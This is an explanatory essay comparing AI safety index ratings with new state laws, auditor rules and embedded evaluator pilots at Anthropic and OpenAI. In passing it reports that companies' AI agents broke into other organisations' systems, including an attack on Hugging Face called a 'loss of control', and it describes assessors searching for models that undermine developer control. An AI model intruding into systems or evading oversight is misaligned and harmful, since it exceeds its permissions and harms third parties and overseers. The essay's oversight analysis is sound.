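Nobody seems to have shown that a company wrote its policy to fit a rater's checklist. Companies have a clear incentive to do so, though, and raters who score documents can't easily detect it. SB 53 makes this riskier, because California can now fine large developers for breaking the promises in their frameworks. Ratings reward companies for promising more, and the law may complement them fairly well if the two together lead to specific, realistic promises.

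### What the law now requires

Raters could only ask companies to publish frameworks and accept outside audits. Lawmakers have turned parts of that request into duties:

| Law | What it adds | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Duties on safety frameworks and incident reporting | From January 2027 |
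| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Audits from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | Duties to assess and reduce severe risks, which developers can show they meet by following a voluntary Code of Practice | European Commission able to enforce since August 2026 |

According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three state laws all stress transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois's law goes furthest towards independent checking, because an auditor can look for evidence that readers of a framework never see.

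Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify". The state trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives government bodies powers to check their claims. The aim is partly to gather evidence for later laws, because acting too early could lock in bad rules and waiting could leave the public exposed.

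California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed a framework must be. Until it does, a company might comply with a document that SaferAI would score very low. A checklist with 65 criteria could help officials distinguish a thin framework from a thorough one, even if they never adopt its scores.

Critics think the California law is too weak. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers traded away safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify for the law's whistleblower protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An index that grades whistleblowing policies in detail can therefore score developers on protections that the law does not guarantee.

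State laws also face opposition from the federal government. Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* covered New York's signing of the RAISE Act and President Trump's executive order on preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal policy.

California nevertheless sued OpenAI in mid-November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested these allegations. A claim under SB 53 could depend on whether OpenAI had followed its own framework, in which case the wording that raters have been scoring would become evidence.

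On 18 November the state also published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). None of these recommendations has become law yet.

### How an audit differs from a rating

An auditor checks a company's records and conduct against a standard, usually with access that outsiders lack. A company that ignores a rater's questions loses some credit but breaks no rule, whereas refusing a legally required audit has legal consequences.

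California has started to regulate who may call themselves an AI auditor, though it does not require developers to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the rules. From January 2029, anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws must register and keep reports for at least ten years. Each report must state the audit's scope, its results and what the company should fix. A company that volunteers for an audit may reduce its legal liability if its AI causes harm.

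Auditors must follow stricter independence rules than any that raters have to follow. They may not take a job if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not assess their own earlier work. SaferAI helped write G42's framework and later rated the company, which would probably have broken the second rule if the rating had been an audit of this kind.

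Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. It also raised the possibility of placing state-approved verifiers inside the leading AI companies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised something similar. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers agreed to work with external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so the White House's 31 December deadline for hiring auditors is not legally binding.

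Raters had long asked for independent audits, but the companies agreed to them only after the public learned that the companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Those incidents and the political pressure that followed are much more likely to have led to the agreement than a C+ rating.

The incidents also exposed a weakness in outside testing, which has mostly examined finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no such test could have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo Research had an interest in making this argument because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but OpenAI's admission that it used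 GPT-5.5 widely before outside tests were complete supports it.

The table compares the index with the two embedded arrangements for which the most detailed terms are public.

| | AI Safety Index | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evidence | Only what the company discloses | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
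| Basis for cooperation | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Control over findings | None for the company | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the public gets | Grades for nine companies and the evidence behind them | Risk assessments of one company | Two reports on one company |

### What Anthropic has done

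Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware and office space, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA. If Anthropic removes something from a report, METR can object publicly without revealing what it was.

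Anthropic had not always offered such generous terms. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

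Money is a bigger problem with the third evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's own rule is that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it, which a firm of Accenture's size may well satisfy. But a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a lab they do other significant business with, and Accenture doesn't meet that stricter standard. Anthropic has also discussed pilots in which non-profits would use their own funding, as the main raters do.

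### What OpenAI has done

OpenAI named four outside assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have different jobs and different terms:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding success.
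- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

This gives assessors more access, but less than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and the work they would do, but said none of it amounted to employee-level access. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

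The limits on talking to staff matter most. Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else. An employee who thinks a safety test was rushed may be unwilling to say so if the conversation has to go through management. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, in a story HeadTopics reposted as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

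OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo Research is also allowed to tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. This lets readers distinguish a finding of no problems from a question the assessors couldn't investigate.

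Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher, noting that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the research teams and that OpenAI described METR's assessment as "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

### What access can and cannot provide

Even good access has limited use without enough time and suitable methods. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The researchers still told the public far more about OpenAI's internal agents than any rater could have learned from published documents.

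The new arrangements have produced little public material so far. SecureBio published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and METR had reviewed several Anthropic risk reports before it got its new access. No findings from the METR team now inside Anthropic, or from OpenAI's four assessors, seem to have appeared by early December. If Apollo Research started when OpenAI announced the pilot, its four months will end in mid-March 2027.

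When the reports arrive, readers won't be able to use them to rank developers. METR will examine one OpenAI training run but a much wider range of evidence at Anthropic, so a worse finding at one company could just mean that METR was able to examine it more thoroughly. A rater could make the comparison fairer by grading the terms of each evaluation, such as whether evaluators can interview staff in private and publish without permission. The Future of Life Institute's current grades don't account for either company's embedded evaluators.
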